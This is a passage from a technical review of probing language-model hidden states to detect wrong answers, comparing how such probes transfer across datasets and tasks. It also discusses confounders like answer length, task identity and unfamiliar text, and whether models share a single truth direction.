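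Orgad and colleagues then subtracted the score of a simple baseline, which uses the lowest logit among the exact-answer tokens. A logit is the model's raw score for a token before conversion to a probability. The transferred probes rarely beat this baseline, except between tasks that need similar skills. The three factual-recall datasets formed one such group and the common-sense tasks another. Probes also transferred from TriviaQA to mathematics but not the other way, which they could not explain. They concluded that models have several "skill-specific" ways of encoding truthfulness.

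The baseline is hard to beat because it needs no training data and so cannot overfit. Even within TriviaQA, a similar baseline built on probabilities matched the probe for the base Mistral model (0.85 against 0.84). The probe may still use different information from the baseline, since two detectors can be equally accurate but miss different errors.

### Probes from different tasks point in different directions

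Poor transfer could come from the probes or from the models. Azizian, Kirchhof and colleagues (2025) tried to find out which in *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks*, using instruction-tuned versions of Qwen 2.5 7B, Phi 4 Mini and Llama 3.1 8B. Their seven datasets were TriviaQA, Natural Questions, SimpleQA, SQuAD (questions about a passage), BioASQ (biology questions), SVAMP (simple arithmetic problems) and GSM8K (longer word problems). A language model judged each answer against the reference answer. The probes were logistic regressions trained on the model's activations at the token that ends the answer or the one before it, taken from the last layer or from 75% of the model's depth. All combinations of token and layer gave similar results.

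Probes transferred among TriviaQA, Natural Questions and SimpleQA, but not between these three and the biology or mathematics questions. Azizian and colleagues call these three factual-recall tasks, but they also list TriviaQA as a reading-comprehension dataset with a context. If the model saw a passage with each TriviaQA question, the probes may have transferred because the three datasets share general-knowledge subject matter or short answers, not because they all require recall from the weights.

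They next compared the probes' directions by cosine similarity, which is 1 for two vectors that point the same way and 0 for perpendicular ones. Most pairs scored below 0.5, but the TriviaQA and Natural Questions pair scored above 0.7. Pairs with more similar directions tended to transfer better (correlation of 0.59).

Azizian and colleagues treat the difference in direction as the cause of the failures, but it accounts for only 35% of the variance in transfer. The evidence is also weaker than it appears, because the seven datasets give 42 train-test pairs but only 21 distinct cosines. "Orthogonal" is too strong for some of these pairs. Two random directions in Qwen's 3,584 dimensions typically have a cosine with an absolute value of about 0.02, so a cosine of 0.3 would be a clear sign of overlap. Cosine similarity also gives every dimension equal weight, although hidden states vary much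 more along some dimensions than others.

Sparse probes gave a second view of the same differences. A penalty on the absolute size of the weights,

λ Σ |wⱼ|,

sets most of them to zero, so the probe relies on few coordinates of the hidden state. These probes were as accurate as the ordinary ones. Those for TriviaQA and Natural Questions shared more than 30% of their coordinates, and most other pairs shared less than 15%. This need not mean that the tasks use different signals. When several coordinates carry the same information, the penalty tends to keep one and drop the rest, and which one it keeps can depend on small differences in the data. Two sparse probes trained on separate halves of one dataset would show how much overlap to expect when the signal really is the same.

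### More varied training data did not close the gap

If a probe learns an accidental cue from each dataset, training it on many datasets might cancel those cues out. For each of seven datasets, Azizian and colleagues trained a probe on the other six and tested it on the one left out. It always did substantially worse than a probe trained on the left-out dataset.

They also gave the six other probes, w₁ to w₆, more help. They looked for the weighted sum

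w = α₁w₁ + … + α₆w₆

that best separated right from wrong answers on the target dataset, using that dataset's own labels to choose the weights. The result still fell short, so the best direction for the new task was not a combination of the six they already had. A larger classifier, with 16 small neural networks and a gate that chose among them, did no better than a linear probe trained on the same six datasets. This was true even when they tuned its settings on the target.

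But a linear probe trained on all seven datasets together performed nearly as well as seven separate probes, each trained on one dataset. A single direction can therefore work fairly well on all seven. However, six of the datasets do not contain enough information to find a direction that also works on the seventh.

Azizian and colleagues used a probe to accept or reject answers on tasks that were new to it, aiming to accept at most 30% of the wrong ones. With the default cut-off, the probe accepted 34% of wrong answers on average, and 69% or more in the worst fifth of cases. A more cautious procedure, designed to keep to the 30% limit on new tasks, lowered the average to 9% but accepted only 24% of correct answers.

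### A detector that transfers better

In *DRIFT*, Bhatnagar, Sun and colleagues (2026) report much better transfer. Their detector is a small transformer with 4 to 30 million parameters. It reads the model's hidden states at one layer for all the question's tokens, and a second version also reads those for the answer's tokens. They used four datasets without supporting texts: TriviaQA, Natural Questions, WebQuestions (questions about named entities) and MMLU-Pro (multiple-choice exam questions in 14 subjects). GPT-4o labelled the answers.

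Choosing the best layer for each target dataset would have used information that a real user lacks, so they fixed layer 19 of Qwen-2.5-7B for every pair. Most transfer scores lay between 0.72 and 0.88 from the question alone, and between 0.75 and 0.93 with the answer. (The layer choice may not have been entirely blind, since layer 20 was about the best for WebQuestions.)

The choice of datasets probably explains much of the contrast between *DRIFT* and the study by Azizian and colleagues. Three of the four datasets in *DRIFT* consist of short factual questions, and none consists of mathematical word problems. On the datasets they share, TriviaQA and Natural Questions, both studies find that detectors transfer. Dataset choice is a weaker explanation for the *DRIFT* result on MMLU-Pro, which has a different format and often requires several steps of reasoning.

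Differences in labeling are a less likely explanation, since both groups used a language model as judge. The choice of layer doesn't seem decisive either. Layer 19 is at 68% of Qwen's depth, and Azizian and colleagues found poor transfer both at 75% depth and at the last layer.

The detectors also read different inputs. One reads a single hidden state after the answer, and the other, a small transformer, reads every token of the question. Within TriviaQA, the transformer scored only 0.8 points (on a 100-point scale) above a simpler network that read the last token of the question. Its advantage could be larger on new datasets, and running each group's detector on the other group's datasets would test this.

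Part of the disagreement is about presentation. Bhatnagar and colleagues emphasise the raw scores, while Azizian and colleagues emphasise the loss compared with a probe trained on the target dataset. Suppose a detector trained on another dataset has an AUROC of 0.72 on MMLU-Pro, and one trained on MMLU-Pro reaches 0.82. Chance is 0.5, so the transferred detector retains 0.22/0.32, or 69%, of the other detector's margin over chance. An author could describe this result as either strong generalisation or a substantial drop.

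Semantic entropy, a baseline that samples several answers and measures how much their meanings differ, needs no labelled training data. It scored between 0.74 and 0.81 on the same model and the same four datasets. The lower half of the range for transferred question-only detectors is no better than these scores, although the detectors need far less compute to run.

### Predicting errors before the model answers

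A question-only probe predicts whether the model will answer correctly before it starts. Moreno Cencerrado, Gonzalvez Hawthorne and colleagues (2025), in *No Answer Needed*, trained mean-difference probes on the last token of TriviaQA questions and tested them on five other datasets. They chose the layer on separate TriviaQA questions, so the other datasets played no part in the choice. Their AUROCs were:

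| Model | TriviaQA | Birth years | Cities | Simple arithmetic | Olympic medals | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.80 | 0.72 | 0.73 | 0.86 | 0.68 | 0.53 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.83 | 0.71 | 0.88 | 0.84 | 0.77 | 0.50 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.76 | 0.80 | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.59 | 0.60 |
| DeepSeek R1 Distill Qwen 32B | 0.74 | 0.83 | 0.88 | 0.85 | 0.64 | 0.55 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.80 | 0.76 | 0.88 | 0.78 | 0.65 | 0.58 |
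| Ministral 8B | 0.73 | 0.68 | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.67 | 0.58 |

Five of the six probes did better on the cities dataset, which asks what country a city is in, than on TriviaQA itself. This may be because the cities questions, such as "In which country is the city of Hungerford located?", differ from one another mainly in how well known the city is. The medals questions, which combine a sport, a year and a country, were harder.

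These probes worked on arithmetic questions such as "What is 5 plus 2?" but were near chance on GSM8K, where the model has to solve a word problem in several steps. At the end of a GSM8K question, the model has not yet done any of these steps. Some signal exists at that point, however, because probes trained on GSM8K reached 65% to 67% accuracy there, compared with 50% for the probes trained on TriviaQA.

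TriviaQA was also the best source of training data overall. Probes trained on the narrower datasets transferred only sometimes, and their directions were mostly close to perpendicular. This fits the view that a probe trained on a narrow dataset learns cues specific to that dataset. The variety of the data mattered more than the amount. About 2,560 TriviaQA questions worked as well as the full set of more than 48,000.

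The probe's ranking of answers transferred better than its cut-off between right and wrong answers. For Ministral 8B, the TriviaQA probe had an AUROC of 0.84 on cities, but its accuracy with the cut-off learned on TriviaQA was only 50%, compared with 77% for a probe trained on cities. The scores on cities had shifted so far that the TriviaQA cut-off no longer separated right answers from wrong ones. A few labelled examples from the new dataset could correct the cut-off.

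A question-only probe might just recognise hard questions. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues tested this with classifiers whose only input was a numerical summary of the question's text from a separate OpenAI model. These classifiers matched or beat the probes on TriviaQA for most models, but transferred worse than the probes to every dataset except GSM8K.

*Masked by Consensus* (Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues, 2026) used a stricter control, predicting one model's errors from the hidden states of another model that had read the same question. Across three models of 7 to 9 billion parameters, this worked about as well as using the model's own hidden states in most cases. Pairs of models were both right or both wrong on about 80% of factual questions, so a probe that predicted one model's errors would also predict most of the other's. On questions where only one model was right, a model's own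 states had an advantage of about 5% for factual recall and none for mathematics. Question-only probes therefore detect something specific to the model, but much of what they detect is difficulty that the models share.

### Transfer within factual recall depends on the model

Kazei (2026), in *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models*, trained question-only probes on each of three datasets and tested them on the other two. The datasets were TriviaQA, PopQA and ConfabQA, a new mix of well-known, obscure and recent facts. A probe's margin is its accuracy minus the accuracy of always guessing the more common label. Averaged over the six transfers, probes on Llama 3.2 3B kept 81% of their within-dataset margin. Probes on Qwen3-1.7B and Gemma 2 2B were, on average, less accurate when transferred than always guessing the more common label.

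The negative margins may exaggerate the failure. The share of correct answers differs between datasets, so a misplaced cut-off could hide a useful ranking, as it did for Ministral on cities. But Bhandari and colleagues found a similar contrast using AUROC. Logistic regression probes trained on TriviaQA and tested on PopQA scored 0.65 on Llama 3.2 3B and were not significantly better than chance on Gemma 2 2B.

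Size doesn't seem to explain why Llama did better. Within PopQA, Llama's probe beat the best classifier based on the question's text by 24.9 percentage points, compared with 4.4 for Qwen3-1.7B and 5.8 for Qwen3-4B, which is larger than the Llama model. Llama also refused 63% of PopQA questions, and Kazei counted refusals as failures, so its probe could have been detecting upcoming refusals. But about 83% of the margin remained when refusals were excluded. Kazei suspects that Llama did better because a stage of Llama 3's training taught it to refuse questions it would otherwise get confidently wrong. The models differ in many other ways, so confirming this would require comparing models that differ only in that stage.

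### Hallucinated names, dates and citations

In *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025) studied long answers instead of short ones. They had models write detailed replies full of names, dates and citations, and used Claude 4 Sonnet with web search to label each of these entities as supported or not. A linear probe then scored every token as the model wrote it. The labels are noisy. A human checker agreed with 84% of a sample of 50 labels, and in a test with planted errors, the labeling procedure wrongly flagged about 16% of the unchanged entities.

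For Llama-3.1-8B, probes trained only on long replies came within 0.05 AUROC of TriviaQA-trained probes on TriviaQA. Probes trained on short answers trailed by about 0.10 when tested on long replies, and adding more short answers to the training data did not close the gap. Long replies contain many kinds of entity in many contexts, so this is a second case where the more varied source transferred better.

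Their probes also worked on MATH, a set of competition problems with no entities to check. On Llama-3.3-70B, the linear probe scored 0.86, compared with 0.79 for semantic entropy. On Llama-3.1-8B, it scored 0.85, level with semantic entropy. This is evidence against a strict boundary between factual recall and mathematics. Unlike the question-only probes that failed on GSM8K, these probes used the whole solution. However, each solution's score was the highest score of any token in it, so longer solutions had more chances to score high, and length could explain part of the result.

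*When the Wrong Key Wins* (2026) also reports transfer across task types. Its detector uses the change in hidden states under a perturbation instead of the states themselves. The detector was trained on TriviaQA and applied unchanged to DROP, a reading-comprehension dataset, where it scored above chance in every configuration and reached 0.85 for a Mistral model.

Obeso and colleagues then tested whether a detector built on one model could find errors in text written by another, using a stronger version of the probe that also makes small trained changes to the model it reads. Across five models of 7 to 70 billion parameters, these detectors usually came within 0.02 to 0.04 AUROC of their performance on their own model's text. The detector's model read the other model's reply and produced its own hidden states, so the test did not move a direction from one model into another, and the writer's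 hidden states could affect the scores only through the text. Larger models made better detectors, and text from larger models was harder to check, perhaps because it contained true facts that the smaller detectors did not know.

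## What do probes pick up instead of truth?

Probes fail on new data for at least two reasons. A probe can learn a confounder, meaning a feature other than truth, such as answer length, that correlates with the label in one dataset. The model's hidden states may also separate true from false less clearly when the input is unfamiliar, in which case no probe will do well. Better training data for the probe can fix only the first problem. Experiments on open-weight models of up to about 70 billion parameters support both explanations.

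### Cues in questions and answers

*The Illusion of Progress* (2025) reports that, for a Mistral model and for HaluEval, wrong answers tend to be longer than right ones and vary more in length. Simple length statistics often matched or beat more complicated detectors of hallucinations (fluent but wrong answers).

A probe can also succeed by recognising the kind of question. A model that guesses on a two-option question is right about half the time, far more often than when it guesses a name. *Quantifying Genuine Awareness in Hallucination Prediction Beyond Question-Side Shortcuts* (2025) points out that a probe may therefore learn to predict "correct" whenever it detects a two-option question. That rule works on held-out questions from the same dataset but is useless on a dataset without such questions.

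### Labels that answer length cannot predict

Bhandari and colleagues tried to remove these cues by changing what the probe has to predict. Their procedure has five steps:

1. Sample answers to each question, drop duplicates, and mark each answer as correct or wrong.
2. Append the word "True" or "False" to the question and answer.
3. Give the text the label 1 if the appended word agrees with the mark, and 0 if it doesn't.
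4. Balance the training data so that each of the four combinations makes up a quarter of it.
5. Train the probe on the hidden state at the appended word.

For a question about the capital of Australia, the four combinations are:

| Model's answer | Appended word | Label |
|---|---|---|
| Canberra (correct) | True | 1 |
| Canberra (correct) | False | 0 |
| Sydney (wrong) | True | 0 |
| Sydney (wrong) | False | 1 |

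Suppose that most long answers are wrong. Half of the long wrong answers end in "True" and have the label 0, and the other half end in "False" and have the label 1. Long correct answers also split evenly. Knowing that an answer is long therefore gives the probe no information about the label, and the same goes for its style or the difficulty of the question. The appended word is equally uninformative by itself, because half of the "True" endings follow correct answers. With z as the label, q as the question, a as the answer and t as the appended word,

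P(z = 1 | q, a) = 0.5 and P(z = 1 | t) = 0.5.

To beat chance, a probe has to combine the appended word with some property of the answer, but that property could still be length. Suppose 70% of short answers are correct, but only 30% of long ones are. A probe that predicts 1 for a short answer followed by "True" or a long answer followed by "False", and 0 otherwise, would then give the right label 70% of the time.

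Bhandari and colleagues mainly used a neural network with three hidden layers, which could learn a rule of this kind. They acknowledge this and leave testing it to later work. A linear probe can't combine the word with the answer in this way, because it only adds up the entries of the hidden state with fixed weights. It can succeed only if the model has already combined them. The linear discriminant reached AUROCs of 0.61 to 0.71 on TriviaQA with these labels and stayed above chance on both new datasets for all three models. These scores are lower than the network's, but harder to explain as a length shortcut that the probe itself computed.

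### Do balanced labels improve transfer?

Bhandari and colleagues trained the probes on 20,000 TriviaQA questions and tested them on HaluEval and PopQA without retraining. They compared the balanced probe with an ordinary one, a network of the same design that predicts "correct" or "wrong" from the last token of the answer. They used separate TriviaQA questions to choose the layer for each probe. Each cell below gives the balanced probe's AUROC first, then the ordinary probe's.

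| Model | TriviaQA | HaluEval | PopQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.76 / 0.77 | 0.74 / 0.65 | 0.65 / 0.54 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.69 / 0.75 | 0.71 / 0.69 | 0.68 / 0.64 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 0.73 / 0.62 | 0.68 / 0.61 | 0.57 / 0.59 |

The balanced probe did better than the ordinary probe in five of the six transfers. On Gemma and Llama, the ordinary probe did better on TriviaQA but worse on both new datasets, as we would expect if it relied on cues specific to TriviaQA. The difference is largest for Gemma on PopQA, where the balanced probe kept 59% of the above-chance performance it had on TriviaQA, compared with 15% for the ordinary probe.

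Qwen doesn't fit this account. Its balanced probe was already better on TriviaQA, so that probe's advantage on HaluEval is weak evidence about shortcuts. The ordinary probe kept 92% of its TriviaQA signal on HaluEval and 74% on PopQA, while the balanced probe kept 77% and 32%. Support for the confounder explanation therefore comes from two small models, and Llama's margin on HaluEval is only about 0.02.

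The balanced probe also differs from the ordinary probe in both its labels and the token it reads. By the time the model processes the appended word "True", it may have compared that verdict with the answer. The ordinary probe reads the hidden state before any verdict appears. When Bhandari and colleagues applied the balanced networks to the last token of the answer, the networks scored 0.70 on Gemma but were not significantly better than chance on Llama or Qwen. The token's position therefore matters and could explain some of the better transfer. Training an ordinary probe at the appended word would show how much of the improvement comes from the labels alone.

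PopQA also has a labelling problem, because requests for clarification count as wrong answers. They make up 15.6% of Qwen's PopQA responses but only about 1% of its TriviaQA responses, so the probe's training data contained few of them. This could help explain why the network did so poorly on Qwen, where even the mean difference scored higher (0.67). But these requests were even more common in Llama's responses (21.7%), and its network transferred to PopQA better than the others.

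### How many dimensions does transfer need?

Bhandari and colleagues also tested how much of Gemma's hidden state the balanced probe needs. They applied singular value decomposition, which ranks directions by how far the data extend along them, to the TriviaQA training states. They then retrained the probe on only the top k of the 2,304 directions. The table gives the share of the full probe's above-chance AUROC that remained on each dataset.

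| Directions kept | TriviaQA | HaluEval | PopQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| 256 | 94% | 97% | 102% |
| 128 | 90% | 98% | 77% |
| 64 | 85% | 95% | 56% |
| 32 | 82% | 86% | 26% |
| 16 | 72% | 75% | not significant |

With 64 directions, the probe lost almost none of its signal on HaluEval but nearly half on PopQA. Someone who tested only on TriviaQA and HaluEval would have concluded that 64 directions were enough.

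This suggests that some of the signal needed for rare entities lies along directions where the TriviaQA activations are small. It doesn't mean that truth takes up 256 dimensions, because the method ranks directions by the size of the TriviaQA activations along them, not by how well they separate correct from wrong answers. A single useful direction could rank 200th, and any cut-off below 200 would remove it.

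The smallest probes, which used only four directions, also show signs of a confounder. Their AUROC on PopQA fell below 0.5 at 14 of the 16 layers tested. A score below chance suggests that a cue has reversed rather than disappeared, as with the probes that failed on the word "not". The largest directions may contain something that accompanies correct answers on TriviaQA and wrong ones on PopQA. Nobody has identified it, and the analysis covers one model with a single training run per setting.

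### When the dataset gives the answer away

Some datasets make the label easy to guess from the text. *PARALLAX* (Hussain and Kantarcioglu, 2026) examined six datasets. In four of them, the prompt contained both a correct answer and a false one, so the hidden states reflect the wording of those answers as well as anything the model knows.

To measure the problem, Hussain and Kantarcioglu built a baseline that scores how many distinctive words the false answer shares with the reference answer, without using the model's internals. It reached an AUROC of 0.98 on HaluEval, 0.89 on a set of legal questions, 0.71 on medical questions and 0.69 on TruthfulQA. They argue that a probe that only matches this baseline has not been shown to detect anything beyond wording.

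The baseline uses the reference answer, which no practical detector would have, and matching its score doesn't prove that a probe relies on wording. In a second, more direct test on Llama-3.3-70B, a probe that reads changes between layers scored 0.96 on HaluEval with the supplied answers but 0.62 when the model wrote its own.

The supplied wording probably accounts for much of that fall, but the two tests also use different errors. ChatGPT wrote the supplied false answers, and a model's own mistakes may be harder to detect. The size of the fall is also uncertain, because *PARALLAX* elsewhere reports 0.91 for the same probe on HaluEval. Bhandari and colleagues avoided the problem of supplied answers in their transfer tests by taking only the questions from HaluEval and having each model write its own answers.

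### When a probe detects the task

Mixing several tasks in one dataset can create another shortcut. The clearest example is RAGTruth, in which models answer questions, summarise news, or describe a business from structured data. All three tasks supply the text the model works from, so RAGTruth doesn't test pure recall, but the same problem can arise in any dataset that mixes easy and hard material.

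In *Representation-based Broad Hallucination Detectors Fail to Generalize Out of Distribution*, Dubanowska, Żelaszczyk and colleagues (2025) noticed that error rates differ between the tasks. For Llama 2 7B, annotators found unsupported content in 86% of the business descriptions, 52% of the answers and 46% of the summaries. Their rule that flags every business description and nothing else reached an AUROC of 0.71, about the same as Azaria and Mitchell's classifier (0.70) and close to ReDeEP, a specialised detector for this kind of error (0.73 to 0.75, depending on the version).

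A small invented example shows how a rule that never examines the reply can score so well. Suppose that 80 of 100 replies are wrong in one task and 40 of 100 in another. Flagging every reply in the harder task catches 80 of the 120 wrong replies, or 67%, and flags 20 of the 80 correct ones, or 25%. For a yes-or-no rule like this one, the AUROC is

0.5 + (0.67 − 0.25) / 2 = 0.71.

Within either task, the same rule has an AUROC of 0.5.

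One version of ReDeEP scored higher on the whole dataset (0.73) than on question answering (0.64), summaries (0.58) or business descriptions (0.40). Dubanowska and colleagues also found that a linear probe on Llama 2 7B could identify the business-description task perfectly from a hidden state. A probe trained on the mixture of tasks could therefore easily learn to recognize the task instead of detecting errors, although this doesn't prove that every probe does.

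Hidden states carry some information beyond the task. Logistic regression scored between 0.64 and 0.69 within the three tasks. Its score fell to 0.51 when Dubanowska and colleagues trained it on RAGTruth and tested it on SQuAD. The two datasets differ in their labels as well as their questions, because people annotated RAGTruth while a language model judged the SQuAD answers.

Later studies disagree about how much signal remains on RAGTruth. Hussain and Kantarcioglu describe every method they tried on it as near chance. *Grounding Probes* (2026) reports an AUROC of 0.894 for a probe on the hidden states of a separate model that reads the text. Length alone gave 0.664, and comparing only replies of similar length lowered the probe's score only slightly, to 0.881. The task shortcut can't explain the whole result either, because the probe still scored at least 0.77 on summaries, its weakest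 task.

Training data may account for some of the disagreement. Hussain and Kantarcioglu trained on 80% of 500 RAGTruth replies, and their own probe had 49,164 inputs. *Grounding Probes* used RAGTruth's full training split. But the dataset's training and test labels follow the same annotation rules, so the probe could still have learned those rules instead of what makes a reply unsupported.

### Shortcuts that the model itself has learned

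The shortcuts described so far come from the data used to train or test a probe. A model can also learn a shortcut during its own training and use it to answer questions. In *When Bias Pretends to Be Truth*, Wang, Dong and colleagues (2025) studied this by planting a shortcut.

They invented 20,000 people, each with six attributes such as a birthplace, a university and an employer, and trained small GPT-2-style models on biographies of half of them. They varied the probability, ρ, that a person's surname determined an attribute, and otherwise drew the attribute at random. At ρ = 0, the model could answer only by remembering the individual. At ρ = 0.9, it could answer about nine in ten questions from the surname alone.

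Wang and colleagues tested detectors by asking the model for the birthplaces of people in its training data and of non-existent people, whose names they made by changing the middle name in a real entry. The detectors had to tell the two groups of answers apart. Linear probes and methods based on the model's output probabilities all got worse at this as ρ rose, including when the researchers continued training an existing model, SmolLM2-1.7B, on the biographies.

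At high values of ρ, the models usually gave non-existent people the birthplace that matched their surname. A model may then produce both kinds of answer in the same way, so its hidden states would differ too little for a probe to tell them apart. Balancing the probe's labels wouldn't solve this, because the model itself uses the surname as a shortcut.

Wang and colleagues also proved that, under certain conditions, a simplified regression model that generalises well makes confident predictions for unseen inputs wherever the correlation holds. Any fixed confidence cut-off below a certain level will therefore miss the errors among those predictions. The theorem covers detectors that use the model's confidence in its output, so it doesn't directly apply to probes.

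For real models, they used SimpleQA and estimated from Wikipedia how strongly the entities in a question and the model's answer were associated. They divided the number of articles that mention both by the number that mention either. One question asked which academic society elected computer scientist Sarita Adve in 2020. The right answer was the American Academy of Arts and Sciences, but the model answered "Association for Computing Machinery". By this measure, the association between "computer scientist" and the wrong answer was 0.0785, compared with 0.0099 for the right one.

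On GPT-OSS-20B and Qwen3-30B-A3B, linear probes and the other detectors did worse as this overlap increased. In the group with the most overlap, most detectors were barely better than chance. This evidence is weaker than that from the surname experiment, because correct answers often share articles with the question too, and the groups may differ in other ways. Still, it suggests that the model's most natural-looking mistakes are among the hardest for a probe to detect.

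### Unfamiliar text

Haller and colleagues tested the other main explanation, that the signal itself weakens on unfamiliar text. Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Knowledge is Brittle*, rewrote the items in four datasets: True-False, TruthfulQA, MMLU and OpenBookQA, a set of science questions. They used ten models from the OLMo, Llama and Gemma families, with 1 to 70 billion parameters. The rewriting took five forms:

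- one to five typos at random positions;
- stray punctuation marks every 5 to 25 characters;
- unusual word order, as in the speech of the film character Yoda;
- machine translation into French or Spanish;
- negation, with the truth labels switched to match.

They measured unfamiliarity by perplexity. For a text of N tokens u₁ to u_N,

perplexity = exp(−(1/N) Σ log P(uᵢ | earlier tokens)).

If a model gives every token in a text a probability of 1/20, the text's perplexity is 20. Haller and colleagues checked whether perplexity reflects what is in the training data, using OLMo, whose training data is public. They counted how often six-token sequences from each version of True-False appeared in that data. Versions with higher perplexity had lower counts (correlation −0.69).

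Haller and colleagues trained a new probe on each altered version of a dataset and tested it on held-out items from the same version. Typos could affect a probe in two ways. They might shift the hidden states so that a different direction separates true from false, in which case the old probe would fail but a new one could learn the new direction. Or they might make the hidden states of true and false items overlap, and then the new probe would fail too. Because each probe was retrained, an outdated direction can't explain a low score, which points instead to overlap in the hidden states.

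The retrained probes did get worse. On the original True-False sentences, linear and non-linear probes for Llama 3.1 8B had an AUROC of at least 0.96. Typos, punctuation and unusual word order raised the sentences' perplexity, and the probes' AUROC fell roughly in line with that rise. When asked whether a statement was correct, the model itself also separated true from false less well on the less familiar versions.

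Negation had almost no effect on the retrained probes. This suggests that, at least for this model, the earlier probes failed on negated sentences because of their training data, and that the model's hidden states still separated true from false.

Translation lowered the scores more than the other changes but didn't measurably raise perplexity, so unfamiliarity, as measured by perplexity, can't explain the drop. The model may represent truth less clearly in French and Spanish, or the machine translation may have changed some of the facts. Perplexity also didn't explain the differences between MMLU topics, since some topics with higher perplexity were more robust.

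Missing knowledge doesn't seem to be the main reason AUROC falls as perplexity rises. When Haller and colleagues kept only the MMLU questions that Llama 3.1 8B answered correctly in their original form, AUROC was higher, but it fell at least as steeply as it did on the full set. They didn't establish whether the model could still answer the altered versions of those questions.

Comparisons between models are less reliable. On True-False, the reported slope of AUROC against perplexity was −0.07 for Gemma 3 4B, −0.43 for Llama 3.1 8B and −1.53 for Llama 3.1 70B. Haller and colleagues call these slopes standardised and conclude that increasing model size may make representations less robust. But a fully standardised slope with one predictor can't fall below −1, so the values must depend on the scale of perplexity in each model. If a model's perplexities cover a narrow range, its slope can be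 steep even when AUROC falls only a little.

The test is also limited evidence that a signal has gone. Haller and colleagues chose the best layer on the original text and used it for the altered versions too, always reading the last token. The signal might have moved to a later layer if the model needed more steps to make sense of the typos. Some changes may also remove information. A typo in the name of a little-known town can leave even a careful reader unsure which town the sentence is about.

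### How to tell the explanations apart

It is most useful to compare a transferred probe with one trained on the new dataset, using the same new examples to test both. If only the new probe does well, the hidden states contain information that the transferred probe does not detect. If both fail, the hidden states at that layer and token may not separate the classes, or the labels may be too noisy.

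However, the new probe may score highly by using a shortcut specific to the new dataset, so the comparison needs the same controls on both datasets, including balanced labels, a text-only baseline, and separate scores for each task or question type. Searching all layers and several tokens would also reduce the risk of concluding that a signal has vanished when it has only moved.

For PopQA, there is evidence for both causes. On Gemma, the balanced probe from TriviaQA scored 0.65 and the ordinary one 0.54, so PopQA contains some signal that the ordinary probe missed. Bhandari and colleagues didn't train a probe on PopQA itself, so we don't know how much more there was to find. Kazei trained question-only probes on it, and the one for Qwen3-1.7B was only slightly better than a classifier that used only the question's text. For that model, a weak signal in the hidden states seems at least as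 likely an explanation as a badly trained probe.

Measuring perplexity and co-occurrence could help separate the two ways hidden states can fail. If the signal weakens because text is unfamiliar, retrained probes should do worst on questions with high perplexity. If the model relies on learned associations, retrained probes should also fail on fluent questions whose wrong answers are closely linked to the subject. An experiment could vary perplexity and association strength separately by adding typos to questions with weak and strong associations and training new balanced probes on each group.

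## Is there one truth direction or many?

A model could represent truth along a single direction for every kind of statement, or a separate direction for each task. It could also have both broad and narrow directions, in which case a probe trained on one dataset would pick up a mixture of them. Experiments on open-weight models of 1 to 70 billion parameters mostly support this last possibility. They also suggest that several reports of perpendicular truth directions rely on a measure that predicts transfer poorly.

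### Training on 41 datasets

*On the Universal Truthfulness Hyperplane Inside LLMs* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2024) looked for a shared direction by widening the training data. The first probe was a logistic regression trained only on TruthfulQA, using the 7-billion-parameter chat version of Llama 2. The probe labelled 82% of held-out TruthfulQA answers correctly, nearly 20 points better than asking the model whether each answer was right. Its accuracy on eight other datasets averaged 54%.

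They then trained a probe on 41 datasets from 14 kinds of task, including sentiment analysis, paraphrase detection and fact checking. They tested it on eight datasets from three other kinds of task.

| Test dataset | Probe trained on TruthfulQA | Probe trained on 41 datasets | Asking the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 60% | 64% | 57% |
| TriviaQA | 55% | 71% | 70% |
| SciQ (science exams) | 51% | 77% | 82% |
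| XSum (summaries) | 58% | 64% | 67% |
| CNN/Daily Mail (summaries) | 52% | 81% | 66% |
| Story Cloze (story endings) | 62% | 71% | 66% |
| HellaSwag (sentence endings) | 50% | 64% | 56% |
| CoPA (causes and effects) | 47% | 62% | 55% |
| Average | 54% | 69% | 65% |

Here too, the variety of the training data mattered more than the amount, since ten examples per dataset worked about as well as 800. Adding training examples from the test datasets raised the average to 79%, so part of what separates right from wrong answers is specific to each dataset.

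The test had two weaknesses. The training data included questions from TriviaQA and Natural Questions, with the answers rewritten as full sentences. GPT-4 also wrote false answers for both training and test datasets, so the probe could have learned to recognise GPT-4's style. Neither problem explains the gains on the three sentence-completion datasets, whose wrong options came with the original data. The probe's input combined the outputs of selected attention heads from several layers into one long vector, so the "universal hyperplane" that Liu and colleagues describe is not a direction within a single hidden state.

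### Why failed transfer doesn't rule out a shared direction

A probe trained on one dataset has no reason to prefer a general direction to one that works only there. Suppose hidden states have two dimensions, one general and one specific to dataset A. Within each class, the values are normally distributed and independent, with a variance of 1. These are the average differences between true and false answers:

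| Dataset | General dimension | Specific dimension |
|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 4 |
| B | 2 | −1 |

The mean difference between true and false answers is (2, 4) on A and (2, −1) on B. With A's mean difference as the probe direction, the average scores of true and false answers on B differ by 2·2 + 4·(−1) = 0, so the AUROC is 0.5, but the general dimension alone would have an AUROC of 0.92 on B. Averaging the two mean differences gives (2, 1.5), which has an AUROC of 0.76 on B.

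There is good evidence that truth directions for simple sentences share a component. Marks and Tegmark's mean-difference probes, trained on statements about cities and their negations, were 96% and 99% accurate on negated statements about Spanish translations in the two larger LLaMA-2 models. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) trained a classifier on the wording alone of the same sentences, and it was right 50% of the time.

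A probe that succeeds on datasets A and B after training on both doesn't show that they share a truth direction either, because it could be the sum of two unrelated directions, each of which matters only in its own dataset. Azizian and colleagues found that the sum of seven separately trained probes did about as well as one probe trained on all seven datasets, and took this as evidence that the directions barely overlap. Testing a probe on a dataset left out of training is therefore a better way to check for a shared direction. Azizian and colleagues' probes failed this test after training on six datasets, while the probe trained on 41 datasets partly passed it.

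### Five kinds of truth and two kinds of lying

Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, argue that directions of different breadth coexist. To test this, they assembled true and false statements of five kinds:

- definitional, such as the number of sides of a triangle;
- empirical, such as the boiling point of water;
- logical, such as what follows from two implications;
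- fictional, such as who carried the ring in *The Lord of the Rings*;
- ethical, in which the model judges whether an action is wrong.

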